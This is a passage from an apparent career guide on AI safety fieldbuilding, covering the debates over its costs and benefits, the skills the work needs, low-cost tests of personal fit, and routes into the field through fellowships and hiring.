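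Bergal replied that anyone who blames fieldbuilding for the companies should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent AI catastrophes. She thinks the world would be worse off without that movement. She also doubts that AI would otherwise have arrived late enough to give society much more useful time to prepare. She thinks people would have faced the same risks with less understanding of them.

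Kidd similarly argued that the safety field was too small to have done much with the extra time if ChatGPT had come out a year or two later. That is plausible for research, but fieldbuilders could have used the time to grow the field, and governments might have used it too. Habryka agrees with Bergal that the benefits must be counted as broadly as the costs. He still finds it quite plausible that the total is negative, though there is no way to test this.

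Bergal expects fieldbuilding done now to speed AI up much less than it may have in the past. Her best argument is that AI already attracts enormous interest and money from people who have never worried about catastrophe. In 2010, a few people with unusual beliefs about AI could make a large difference to its development, but a new reading group is unlikely to do so today.

Habryka's main complaint is that most fieldbuilding undermines what other fieldbuilding has done well, so some of it is predictably very good for the world and some very bad. By his short test, a programme does harm if it mostly sends people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining power for themselves, and good if it mostly sends them where the main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately. He stressed that this was only a rough summary of his view.

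The test is easy to apply in extreme cases. A fellowship that prepares engineers to train larger models fails, and one that teaches journalists to report on AI passes. A fellowship that places people in government is harder to judge, since its alumni gain power but may also be the only people there who understand the technology. A safety team at an AI company fails because of where it is, even if it publishes findings that alarm the public. The test is more useful as a warning than as a final judgment, so an organiser whose programme fails it should look closely at what alumni do in their jobs.

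### Growing too fast

According to Kidd, an influential memo in 2022 argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the quality of the field. MATS took the worry seriously at the time and accepted that newcomers might be naive or adopt their mentors' views without examining them. After a month, fellows had to submit a plan explaining what danger they were working on and how their project would reduce it. MATS also invited speakers who disagreed with each other, and usually housed fellows with people from other research streams. Any residential programme could copy these measures with little effort or expense.

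By November 2025 Kidd had lost patience with the argument. He wrote that he did not really understand it, because the field can attract many people and still enforce high standards when they apply for grants or for programmes such as MATS. Forums can moderate weak posts, and funders can slow growth if it goes wrong. He added that average quality might not fall, since most smart people don't work on AI safety yet, and that he expected a larger field to achieve more even if it did.

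Habryka answered that rejected people don't simply go away. Once they feel they belong to the field, they may resent those who turn them down and learn to look like the people who get in. Every way of judging talent then becomes less reliable, and in the worst case organised groups try to weaken the field's judgement so they can enter. He compared this with the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd said MATS faced little such pressure, though he allowed that it might come with time or affect the field as a whole, and added that elite universities have survived it.

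Later standards work less well when weak applicants can pass them for the same reason they passed earlier ones. Suppose 6,000 people apply to an introductory programme, 100 of them strong, and its test passes 80% of the strong applicants and 5% of the rest. The programme admits 80 strong people and 295 others. If a later programme gives them all an unrelated but equally accurate test, 64 strong people and about 15 others pass, so 81% of those admitted are strong. But if the 295 passed the first test because they had learned what assessors want to hear, and half of them pass the later test for the same reason, 64 strong people and about 148 others get through, and only 30% are strong.

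So whether Kidd or Habryka is right depends on whether each stage tests something different or applicants can prepare for all the stages in the same way. They also disagree about whether MATS's fellows have improved, which makes it hard to use MATS as proof for either view. A programme can protect itself by changing its tests often and relying on evidence that takes months to produce, such as a finished project. Habryka also recommends telling people as early as possible when things won't work out, before they have built their lives around getting in.

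### Harm to the people recruited

Fieldbuilders can give bad advice. 80,000 Hours says they may steer someone towards work that does less good than the person's other options, or even towards harmful work. It has seen this happen but thinks good outcomes are much more common, because most fieldbuilding prompts people to think carefully about their careers, and people tend to notice when advice doesn't suit them. This is more reassuring about a conversation with a career adviser than about a weekend retreat for twenty-year-olds, who may find it harder to notice unsuitable advice.

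Participants seem to be taking greater risks. Kairos reports that many more of them are making what it calls highly risky moves, such as leaving university or well-paid jobs. If a student drops out because AI seems two years from taking over research, and it turns out to be ten, the student is left without a degree even though the field has gained a researcher.

Fieldbuilding may encourage more people to take the risk of entering AI safety than the field can employ. Kidd estimates that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. If it grows by 25% a year, the rate he gives for working researchers, it will add 500 to 1,000 jobs in the next year, while fellowships train around 2,000 researchers a year. That makes two to four fellows for each new job. The true ratio may be lower, because jobs also open up when staff leave, some people do several fellowships, and funding is growing quickly,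 but many fellows will still not find a job in the field.

In 2024, one respondent to the MATS alumni survey had applied for safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Another said the programme had left them feeling that they had no place in the community. Most comments were warm, but at least one of the 29% doing independent research found it gruelling and lonely. MATS counted these independent researchers towards its headline figure of 78% working on alignment. That is fair for measuring how much research gets done, but many of them presumably had neither a salary nor an employer.

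Kidd notes that people rejected by Harvard or Google can usually go to another good university or company, but AI safety may be too small to offer a second choice. He thinks many rejected applicants should do a computer science PhD or take an ordinary technology job. He likes the idea of publishing application statistics, and would like to offer people individual advice but says it is very expensive. *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes that employers recruit jointly and keep lists of candidates who have already passed their checks, so that someone who comes second for one job doesn't have to start again.

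Organisers can do more before anyone resigns. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* argues that most newcomers to effective altruism should not immediately drop their planned careers, even if they think its causes are important. Newcomers to AI safety could first try a part-time project or ask their university for a leave of absence. Max Nadeau took one semester off for an internship at Redwood Research and still graduated. A programme that encourages people to leave secure positions should also tell them what share of its past participants found paid work and how long it took.

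Some people shouldn't switch to AI safety. One commenter on Bergal's essay had met dozens of people with experience in other worthwhile causes who seemed to feel pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills or interests. Another replied that AI is an emergency and that many people, though not everyone, should drop what they are doing. Kairos has tried using careful wording in its decision emails to encourage applicants who might do more good elsewhere to consider other work, without discouraging those who take rejection too hard.

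### A small world with few funders

Student groups, fellowships and employers often share the same funders, friends and reading lists. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community that influenced these choices also influences how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

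In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that the field has its own philanthropies, non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations, and that many of its members studied computing, mathematics, philosophy or physics. In her view, the field used such institutions as other movements always have, and its quick success showed how fragile they were. She did not accuse it of distorting how they work.

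One danger is that everyone makes the same mistake. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that friends, colleagues and couples are spread across the funders, non-profits and AI companies, so people may mistake groupthink for truth. Its example is the popularity of mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study language models complained that eager trainees were reinventing existing methods. Fellowships can spread such errors quickly because each cohort learns from mentors whom the same small group respects.

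The field also neglects some methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that safety fellowships train junior researchers well but reflect the field's narrow choice of methods. Cost is part of the reason, since a paper based on computer experiments can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Funders who request technical work also discourage researchers from proposing other kinds.

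*Whose Safety?* goes much further, drawing on the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres to trace the field's intellectual roots to a second wave of eugenics. It also objects that AI companies write their own safety rules without consulting the communities that AI affects. An idea's history can't settle whether it is true, and plenty of newcomers worry about AI because of what they have seen it do. But the complaint about consultation doesn't depend on that history. Fieldbuilders decide whom to train, and they could ask people outside the field which harms deserve attention.

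Insiders have reasons for keeping to themselves. Researchers told Transformer that working with people they know is much quicker, and that even the fastest conferences take around three months to publish a paper. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes letting the community stay close but requiring researchers to document their methods and share their materials so that outsiders can check them. A fellowship could require this of every final project. It could also recruit a few mentors from university departments that have never taken its funders' money.

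Dependence on one funder makes these harms harder to correct. Open Philanthropy handed its funding for most university AI safety groups to Kairos, so a student whom Kairos turns down may have few other places to apply. The funder can also disappear. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave the field a lot of money in 2022, then dissolved that year when his exchange went bankrupt.

*A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. But the government money comes through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which mostly fund research, so it may do little to support a campus group or a workshop.

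### Political attacks

These close ties have also become a political problem. AFP reported in November 2026 that a White House memo had attacked effective altruism and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called organisations linked to it part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said people sometimes misinterpret the movement's ideas and that the movement could explain them better.

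The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* claims to have found evidence of a premeditated campaign behind the July open letter. Much of the evidence consists of past jobs, donations and shared funders. The article mentions, for instance, that one organiser has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and spoke at a conference in 2016. In a field this small, almost anyone who has worked on AI safety for ten years will have connections like these. They show that the organisers knew each other, but they don't show that somebody directed them.

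Fieldbuilders can have a conflict of interest when their funders hold shares in AI companies. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, help fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz replied that the shares are all held by his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models for testing. Even so, a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well. A career adviser whose salary comes from such a foundation should disclose this when someone asks whether to work at Anthropic.

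Publicity can expose participants as well as organisers. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* linked a member of a safety fellowship to a protest group that does not disclose its donors, using the fellowship's public announcement of its 14 new members. The story would have been much weaker if the protest group had named its donors. Organisers should publish who funds them and ask participants, especially those who hope to work in government, before putting their names and employers online.

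## Skills the work needs and how to test your fit

Much of the good and harm that fieldbuilders do depends on small judgements, so it matters who does the work. For example, an organiser needs to notice when a student is only agreeing to please her, so that she can slow down and ask what he really thinks instead of counting him as a success.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal writes that suitable people are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, good at operations or good at explaining the subject, and that nobody needs all four. She thinks explaining matters most for people who write or make videos, while those who run programmes and events depend more on the other three. "Social skill" is a broad term, and someone who is good company at a retreat may be bad at deciding whom to invite. It helps to ask which task goes wrong when a person lacks a particular skill.

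### What goes wrong without each skill

Poor organisation shows in the last week before an event, and again when it's time to run the next one. Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's job advertisement for a *Workshops and Events Lead* covers the Harvard and MIT workshops, which have about 40 participants and 10 guests each. They run five times a year, and the organisation wants to increase that to eight. At that rate, a disorganised person can't keep rescuing workshops by staying up all night.

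Poor judgement of people takes longer to show. Kairos' *Head of Groups* job listing warns that much of the job is deciding which student organisers to back and whom to hire, often on limited evidence. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* had helped to recruit for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, at workshops between 2018 and 2020. The person they most obviously influenced arrived uninterested in AI safety, left intending to work on it, and a few months later took a capabilities job at OpenAI. Recruiters spend very little time with people who may act on the conversation for years. A good judge of people asks what the recruit plans to do next and keeps in touch.

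A weak teacher answers every question herself, and a mentor can fail by giving everyone the advice that once worked for her. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good mentors also raise people's aspirations, which is hard to do without listening first. Managers, unlike teachers and mentors, have to make decisions that their staff may dislike. Some people manage only because nobody else can. An interviewee in the 2026 study of generalist hiring described researchers who had become managers out of duty and were learning the job from courses and AI tools.

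Bad writing wastes other people's time. If a mentor reads a page of notes and still can't tell what the fellow needs, the two of them spend their weekly half-hour working it out. Bad writing also spoils invitations, rejection emails and funding proposals.

Event organisers need some technical understanding, and how much depends on the role. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative wants someone who can hold a substantive conversation with a safety researcher and see why a workshop topic matters. An organiser who can't do this tends to invite well-known people who have little to say to each other. FAR.AI expects more of its *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, who designs agendas and helps decide which new research areas deserve investment.

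In *Kairos is hiring founding generalist and SPAR contractor*, Kairos asked for someone who would come up with ideas, test them and expand the ones that worked. People who lack this initiative are easiest to spot in the quiet weeks between events, because they may look competent as long as someone is giving them instructions.

80,000 Hours says the one trait that successful fieldbuilders share is commitment to the aim. It reasons that fieldbuilders may never see the full effect of their work, and that sincere belief helps them inspire others. Commitment also matters when nobody is checking an organiser's decisions, because an uncommitted organiser has little reason to tell a promising applicant that they would do more good elsewhere, or to close a programme that funders still like.

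### The mix in five jobs

| Job | What it depends on most | What can be weaker at first |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager | Organising, fair selection, coordinating mentors, learning from results | Research experience |
| Research manager | Wanting to help people, coaching, honest criticism, enough technical understanding to ask good questions | Public speaking, fundraising |
| Event organiser | Organising under pressure, knowing whom to invite, keeping up relationships | Managing staff |
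| Group organiser | Starting things unasked, one-to-one conversations, teaching the basics | Managing paid staff, formal budgets |
| Founder | Judging what the field needs, starting things unasked, hiring, writing a clear case for money | Accounts and payroll, which others can do |

Programme managers at MATS lead selection, build assessments that work for large numbers of applicants, and analyse what happens to fellows after the programme. Someone who likes meeting people but dislikes working with data would enjoy only part of the job.

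Research managers rely on different mixes of skills. In *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes divides 15 imaginary skill points among the main parts of the role, giving six to managing people, four to supervising research, three to managing projects and two to life coaching. His colleagues divided theirs very differently. MATS hopes each research manager will bring some expertise in at least one of theory, engineering, management and communication, but doesn't expect all four. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* ranks wanting to help other people above any of these skills, on the grounds that a newcomer can learn project management or AI safety but probably can't learn to enjoy helping. That may be too pessimistic, but someone who finds other people's problems tedious is probably a poor fit for the role.

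According to MATS's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, "amplifiers" staff most fieldbuilding organisations, including MATS. These are people who know enough to be useful researchers but are better at communicating and managing, and research employers increasingly want them too. The description fits research managers well but event organisers less well, since many event organisers never need to be able to do research.

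### How much does an outsider need to know?

Some interviewees in the 2026 study thought a senior professional could learn the field in weeks. One organiser, who had run a small national safety group, doubted this and worried mainly that people without a real understanding of the field's competing views would be promoted into jobs that need it. An employer can refuse to promote them, which makes for an awkward workplace, or can require that understanding when hiring. An accountant may be content never to run the organisation, but a programme manager with fifteen years' experience probably won't be. Even if the first employer is careful, a second may see a safety organisation on the person's CV and offer them a job they can't do.

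The interviewees also disagreed about research managers. One thought a strong project manager who knew nothing about research would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more.

A newcomer can learn in two weeks who works on what, and that some people think safety jobs at AI companies do more harm than good. Learning to predict what those people would say about a new case, such as a fellowship sponsored by one of the companies, takes much longer. An estimate of "weeks" to learn the field is therefore believable only if the newcomer works alongside a colleague who can already make such predictions. Employers could test for this skill by asking a candidate to argue both sides of a current dispute, then having a supporter of each side mark the answer.

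One commenter on Kidd's essay set a higher bar for founders, recommending that people start an organisation only after some experience in the field, because founders constantly have to judge what is best with no mentor to defer to. The commenter thought fieldbuilding was a bit less risky than research in this respect, but still wanted founders to have strong connections and a sense of what works, and suggested that outsiders could pair up with someone experienced. The commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one very experienced co-founder, although another person asked whether Apollo Research had one at the start.

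MATS is more open to outsiders in its Founding and Field-Building track. One stream, on fieldbuilding and support for research, accepts people with either a strong record in AI safety operations or impressive experience elsewhere, such as helping to scale a start-up as an early employee or spending five years at a top consultancy and advancing faster than most. All applicants need a strong motivation to reduce the risk of losing control of a misaligned superintelligence. These criteria are only limited evidence that outsiders can do the work, because fellows get weekly guidance from people who know the field, and a new head of programmes may not.

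Read literally, the motivation requirement would exclude a capable person who worries mainly about governments misusing AI. One critic of the interview study objected more broadly that the demand for full commitment to the mission is one of the things that make AI safety unattractive to talented people. Some employers put commitment first because they can teach people about the field but can't teach them to care. Others say that applying for a job with the salaries and prospects on offer already shows enough commitment, and that stricter screening only loses good candidates.

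Employers who require staff to take the danger from AI seriously have the better case for jobs that involve persuading people. A recruiter who privately thinks the danger is overblown will either mislead students or be bad at recruiting. But for someone who arranges visas and venues, it should be enough to think the work worthwhile and do it well. For both kinds of job, what candidates have done is better evidence of fit than their fluency in the field's vocabulary, which anyone can pick up.

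### Good at almost anything?

80,000 Hours quotes advice from Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group before joining the organisation: "If you think you'd be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding." This makes some sense because most fieldbuilding organisations are small, and the same person may interview applicants, fix a budget and chair a discussion in the same week.

A record of doing several different jobs well is much better evidence of fit than believing you'd be good at the work or getting top marks in every subject. Many confident people have never run anything, and good grades show that a student can learn, but not that she can arrange lodging for thirty people in time for an event.

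The advice also leaves out what else a versatile person could do. Suppose Ana would produce 10 units of value as a researcher or 6 as an organiser, and Ben would produce 3 as a researcher or 5 as an organiser. Ana is better at both, and McKinnon's rule implies that she should organise. But if the field needs one of each, it gets 15 units when Ana does the research and Ben organises, and only 9 the other way round.

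Ben might conclude that fieldbuilding isn't for him, which would also be a mistake. A superb event organiser doesn't need to be a good generalist, and specialised jobs are becoming more common as organisations grow. At MATS, for example, a programme manager can concentrate on finding and selecting talent. A more useful version of the advice would be to try fieldbuilding if you have done several kinds of work well and none stands out far above the rest.

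### Who should probably do something else

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative is unusually direct in saying that its events job will frustrate people who want credit for what their work leads to. If two people meet at a workshop and later write an important paper, the organiser's name won't be on it. Trevor Levin told Bergal that fieldbuilding often has more social contact and faster feedback than other work, and many people find that rewarding. But thanks from participants won't satisfy somebody who wants to have a body of work to point to in ten years. The main exceptions are fieldbuilding jobs that involve writing or making videos, which do produce one.

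People who like to know one subject thoroughly will probably be unhappy too. 80,000 Hours says fieldbuilders work across many areas, but often rather shallowly. The former MATS research manager who wrote the advice for newcomers enjoyed working this way and disliked doing research.

Events work and new organisations may be a poor fit for people who need a settled routine. The work is intense before a workshop and much slower afterwards, the duties change, and there may be no experienced colleague to learn from. An established programme with a regular calendar would suit these people better, though even MATS wants staff who are comfortable switching projects.

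Being unsure about AI risk is a reason to choose the work carefully. Someone with doubts can lead a good reading group, perhaps a better one, because participants will feel free to disagree. But she shouldn't urge people to change careers based on a belief she doesn't hold. 80,000 Hours accepts that thinking most current safety work is harmful is a valid reason to stay out, but it has also seen critics of the mainstream do valuable fieldbuilding for the work they believe in.

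Somebody with exceptional prospects in research or policy should usually stay there and help others on the side. It's a good sign if other teams build on her work, or if several experts who don't know each other would compete to hire her, but one job offer isn't evidence of exceptional prospects.

Some people are drawn to fieldbuilding because they really want to be researchers. They can ask whether they would be delighted, as a good research manager would be, if a fellow they had helped published the paper they had always wanted to write themselves.

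### Four tests, cheapest first

In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, Kairos and Constellation argue that organisations won't give important jobs to untested juniors, who have nowhere to get tested. Small projects can give them some of that testing. A commenter who helps run educational programmes said that many of the team's best people were volunteers who had got things done, and that the team now holds volunteer days partly to find more of them.

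You can learn something about your fit in an afternoon. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative pays strong candidates to complete tasks such as designing a workshop agenda or planning how to approach guests. You can try one of these tasks yourself and ask an experienced organiser to criticise the result. The tests below take longer, and the hours given are rough estimates.

| Test | Time | Results that favour continuing | Results that count against it |
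|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitate one course group | 25 hours over 5 weeks | Participants argue with each other as well as with you; quiet people begin to speak; you want another group | You did most of the talking; you dreaded the calls |
| Run one event for 20 people | 30 hours over a month | The people you most wanted came; some of them met again without your help; you fixed problems before guests noticed | You put off the dull jobs; a friend had to rescue the evening; you would rather have been a guest |
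| Help a programme part-time | 84 hours over 12 weeks | Staff gave you harder work and asked you to stay; you finished things without reminders | Staff had to chase you; you liked only the conversations about research |
| Run a three-month project | 480 hours over 12 weeks | You chose a problem yourself and changed the plan when it wasn't working; strangers used the result | After a month you were still waiting for someone to tell you what to do; only friends used the result |

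Luck strongly affects the small tests. If each participant in a competently run course has a 70% chance of finishing, a group of eight will shrink to four or fewer about 19% of the time. So one shrunken group is a reason to ask participants what happened and try again. Two in a row would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so a facilitator should take that more seriously, unless other groups on the course shrank too.

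The part-time test works best when it resembles the job. Kairos' *SPAR Part-Time Contractor* offered remote work for at least seven hours a week, which is the basis for the 84-hour figure. For research management, the former MATS manager first recommends mentoring for Algoverse, a research programme where other people supply the technical expertise and mentors get training and weekly check-ins. The manager's second recommendation is assisting at an ML4Good bootcamp, which gives practice in teaching and planning.

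Someone who helps select applicants can also test her judgement of people. Before seeing her colleagues' scores, she can score 20 applications and write a sentence explaining each decision, then look up the applicants six months later. She will get many wrong, as experienced assessors do. She should look for mistakes she keeps making, such as overrating people who write the way she does.

A three-month project takes far more time, so it should come after at least one encouraging result. Fellows in one of the MATS streams have a week or two to choose a project and spend the rest of the time carrying it out, and that is a sensible deadline for anyone. A failed project isn't a bad result in itself. A founder who discovers in week five that nobody wants her database, and by week eight has built something people do want, has shown the judgement that founders need.

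Applying for a job also tests your fit, and you are often paid for it. Kairos gives candidates for its head of groups role a paid exercise of up to three hours, and later a paid three-day trial. A single rejection is weak evidence against continuing. The former MATS manager, for example, wasn't good enough at first but got an offer about three months later.

### Three invented cases

Hannah is in her last year at university and runs its AI safety group. In two years the group has grown from 10 regular members to 35. Her two deputies could run it for the autumn term without her, and three members she encouraged to apply for fellowships got in. She has been offered a twelve-week research fellowship and a year's paid work helping groups at other universities. Her only research so far is a course project that her supervisor called solid.

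According to 80,000 Hours, most of the student organisers Kairos supports go on to research roles, even though their experience would make them good fieldbuilders. So Hannah should ask whether she wants to do research or just admires the people who do. She already has good evidence that she can organise and almost none that she can do research, so the fellowship would teach her more about her fit. She asks the employer offering the organising job to hold it until October, and it agrees. Before taking the fellowship, she writes down that she will stay in research only if her mentor ranks her among the best fellows he has supervised and she wants to continue the project when nobody requires it. If the employer had refused to wait, she should have taken the organising job.

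Graham is 46 and has managed operations at a hospice charity for twelve years. He recently read a book about AI risk, finds it alarming, and knows nobody in the field. He has seen a vacancy for the head of a fellowship, a job that includes choosing mentors. He shouldn't apply yet, because he can't tell a weak research agenda from an unfashionable one. But he knows more about budgets, hiring and unhappy staff than most people in AI safety. In the 2026 study, the interviewee with the most hiring experience considered non-profit work the best sign in a candidate for operations.

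Graham keeps his hospice job, takes a 25-hour course and spends seven hours a week helping a small fellowship. After three months he has halved the time it takes to pay expenses and settled a dispute between two colleagues. He can explain why people disagree about safety jobs at AI companies, though a critic of the companies had to correct him on an important point. He decides to apply for operations jobs at programmes where someone else chooses the mentors, and to wait a year before reconsidering whether to run a fellowship. If he had finished the course unconvinced that the danger from AI was serious, he should have stayed at the hospice.

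Noor has worked in safety research for four years, and other teams have built on two of her papers. She spends four hours a week mentoring two fellows, who both call her the best mentor they have had. Their programme has now offered her the job of head of research management. She is tempted, partly because her current project is stuck.

A researcher is offered a job supporting fellows. She has enjoyed talking to bright people about problems close to her own, but that is only part of the job. To try the rest, she spends three months supporting a fellow in an unfamiliar area, helping with the schedule, job applications and a falling-out with a co-author. She looks forward to discussing the experiments but keeps postponing everything else. She turns the job down, stays in research and sets aside one day a week for mentoring. Accepting would have been the right choice if she had enjoyed the whole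 role and cared as much about the fellow's progress as about her own papers.

A part-time trial can still mislead Noor. One researcher who became co-director of a Cambridge AI safety group in 2024 had expected to return to research after a year, but found running projects and managing a team more enjoyable. If Noor's project is still stuck next summer, she would learn more from taking a few months' leave to run a cohort than from another year of mentoring one day a week.

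## Getting in, pay, promotion and leaving

Someone whose trials went well still has to find an employer. Kairos and Constellation describe a familiar path that researchers can follow, through BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR and MATS to a junior research post. Aspiring fieldbuilders have usually run a strong student group and hoped to be hired. In April 2026 the two organisations estimated that the existing programmes led to only 5 to 10 fieldbuilding hires a year.

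### Routes in, and whom they suit

Applying directly suits people whose jobs also exist in other industries. Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at Apollo Research, previously worked outside AI safety, at BCG X, Shopee and Singapore's Public Service Division. Yordanos Asmare spent over a decade in talent and operations at venture capital firms, start-ups and charities before leading people operations at FAR.AI. Both were due to speak about how they got into the field on BlueDot Impact's online panel *AI Safety Needs Generalists*.

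Students can build a track record by running an AI safety group. Helena Tran, another panellist, founded the one at UC Irvine and became a programme manager at Constellation. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* argues that students early in their degrees rarely find a better opportunity, because organisers may do operations, strategy, events and recruiting in the same week.

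Part-time work suits people who can't give up a salary. SPAR's part-time projects now include a generalist category, with more than a dozen projects in the round that closed in August 2026. Some part-time work is paid, and Kairos offered $25 to $45 an hour in *Kairos is hiring founding generalist and SPAR contractor*.

People can also move into fieldbuilding from research or policy. Oliver Kurilov paused a PhD at Columbia and now runs events and courses at LISA for professionals moving into AI safety. This route is most useful for jobs that involve judging research. For example, MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) asks for someone who can say whether MATS should support more of one research agenda or another. The suggested backgrounds are grantmaking, research with a PhD or similar experience, and running talent programmes.

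### Programmes for generalists

| Programme | When and where | Support | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator Residency | 15 June to 28 August 2026, Berkeley | $6,000 a month, housing and travel | 27 |
| MATS Founding and Field-Building track | 28 September to 4 December 2026, Berkeley and London | $5,000 a month, housing and meals | Not stated |
| Astra Fellowship | Five months, Berkeley | $8,400 a month | A few for fieldbuilders |
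| Gen Stream | One week, London; next dates not set | No stipend advertised | About 15 |

The Generator Residency let people try the work under someone already doing it. According to Kairos and Constellation's account of the first residents, Matt Handzel was chief of staff to Jeff Alstott, who is starting a new organisation, and spent most of his time recruiting. Eliana Du was chief of staff to the head of Constellation's events and visitors team, and Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and strategy at METR. Each now has a senior person who can describe their work to the next employer.

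The organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have a full-time one within a year of the programme's end, by August 2027. They don't seem to have published placement results yet. If 14 of the 27 went into fieldbuilding, the residency would have produced more hires than the older programmes did in a year, although some of those people would have found jobs without it.

The first round of MATS's new track was due to end on 4 December. MATS is offering the track again in winter 2027, but applications have closed. The mentors want very different people. MATS lists one stream at Halcyon where generalists match thousands of people in a database to organisations that might want them. Applicants for it need at least five years in recruiting or similar work. Another stream is at Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems and wants help running events. Someone hoping to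 found an organisation would learn little from either, so applicants should choose a stream as carefully as they would a job.

The Astra Fellowship is mainly for researchers, but it has a few places for fieldbuilders and has recently accepted some founders. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* page, over 80% of the first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. That figure covers the whole cohort, so it shows little about a fieldbuilder's chances.

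Gen Stream is for people at an earlier stage, particularly student organisers and career-changers in Britain and Europe. Participants spend five days meeting people in the field, completing an individual work trial and building something for a partner organisation. They leave with a piece of assessed work. The programme is still at an early stage. Its website has placeholders for the next dates and the contact address, and the organisers warn that a cohort may not run. The week could be useful, but it is too uncertain to plan a career change around.

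### How employers choose

Nearly all the employers in the 2026 interview study said or implied that they mostly hired through personal connections. They might already know the person, meet them at a conference or hear about them from a colleague who was leaving. Open advertisements often brought few applicants, or people who knew too little about the field.

Other employers get far too many applicants. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, by the same pair, draws on 25 more interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation had received 670 applications for one special projects post. Giving each applicant five minutes would take 56 hours, and one interviewee said each CV gets 30 seconds. Recruiters also described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss their supposed experience on a call.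 A recommendation from a trusted colleague spares recruiters much of this screening.

People whom nobody in the field knows are at a disadvantage. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about candidates' values that really tested whether the candidates had attended the right events or knew the right vocabulary. Nine candidates didn't know what employers were looking for. One had spent a decade in product development and kept hearing that they should show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count.

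Hiring can also be very slow. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Some organisations would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. A commenter who had worked in financial services thought this was backwards, arguing that bad hires are a normal part of business and an unfilled post is usually worse. A bank can absorb a bad hire more easily than a charity with 12 staff. Still, eight months is a long time in this field, where Kairos grew from 3 people to 12 in about that time.

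All this makes some outsiders doubt that there is a shortage. In a discussion of generalist careers, one argued that if demand were so high, nobody would have to do months of unpaid work to get a job, and that employers should at least say they are short of *highly skilled* generalists. Ben West, who was hiring generalists, replied that this is hard to put in an advertisement. He worried that "senior" would put off talented young people, and that asking for high skill would mostly test applicants' confidence. He said that asking people he trusts for names works well, but means he doesn't hire outside his own circle.

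Kairos hopes its shared database of applicants and participants, Talent Commons, will widen that circle. It would replace the private referrals and mismatched spreadsheets that organisations now send each other. MATS, Constellation and Kairos's own programmes are working on an early pilot. Kairos also wants to use the database to run joint applications to research programmes and track what participants do later.

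The database will be little help to an experienced professional who has never applied for anything in AI safety. If the contributing organisations tend to misread outside experience, others using the database could also repeat their mistakes. Kairos could check this by reporting how many people hired through Talent Commons had no earlier connection to the field.

One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former American government scheme. Graduates in any subject took one national assessment of writing, analysis and communication, and every federal agency recognised the result. Those who passed had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but half a dozen fellowships could agree to accept the same work test for programme managers.

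### What an outsider can show

Finished work gives an employer something to judge besides a CV. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to enter the field as a freelance web designer. She studied what users of AISafety.com needed and led a redesign of its events page. For another organisation, she rebuilt a campaign website and set up a database of signatures. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract.

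People had repeatedly advised Marais to write in public, but she thought this was a poor use of time for someone in a role such as operations. West agreed and would rather see candidates succeed at the task they want to be hired for, though he thought an essay on recruiting might be one of the better ways for a recruiter to show skill.

The right evidence depends on the job:

- An event organiser can show the budget, explain why each guest was invited, and report what they did afterwards.
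- A would-be programme manager can show how she scored applicants and how well the scores predicted their later work.
- A recruiter can find ten candidates for a real vacancy and report how many the employer interviewed.
- Someone in operations can show how long a task took before and after she changed it.

The best evidence also comes with a reference the employer can call. References matter because CVs can make candidates look stronger or weaker than they are. One organisation found that people with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a less obvious candidate excelled by setting priorities well and thinking independently.

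Volunteers should limit how much unpaid work they do. Marais had heard of organisations taking advantage of people who are worried about AI, need experience and feel they ought to make sacrifices. Before starting, a volunteer can agree on a specific result, an end date, a reference and permission to show the work to others. If the organisation wants more work, she can ask for a contract. One commenter suggested that employers offer more short paid contracts, for instance to improve their hiring process or write a communications plan. These would give both sides better evidence than several more interviews.

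Career-changers also need to decide how much time and money they can risk losing. Seven of the professionals in the second round of interviews felt that continuing was no longer sustainable. Most had come forward after reading an article about problems with hiring, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people. But three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and applying before resigning would have been safer.

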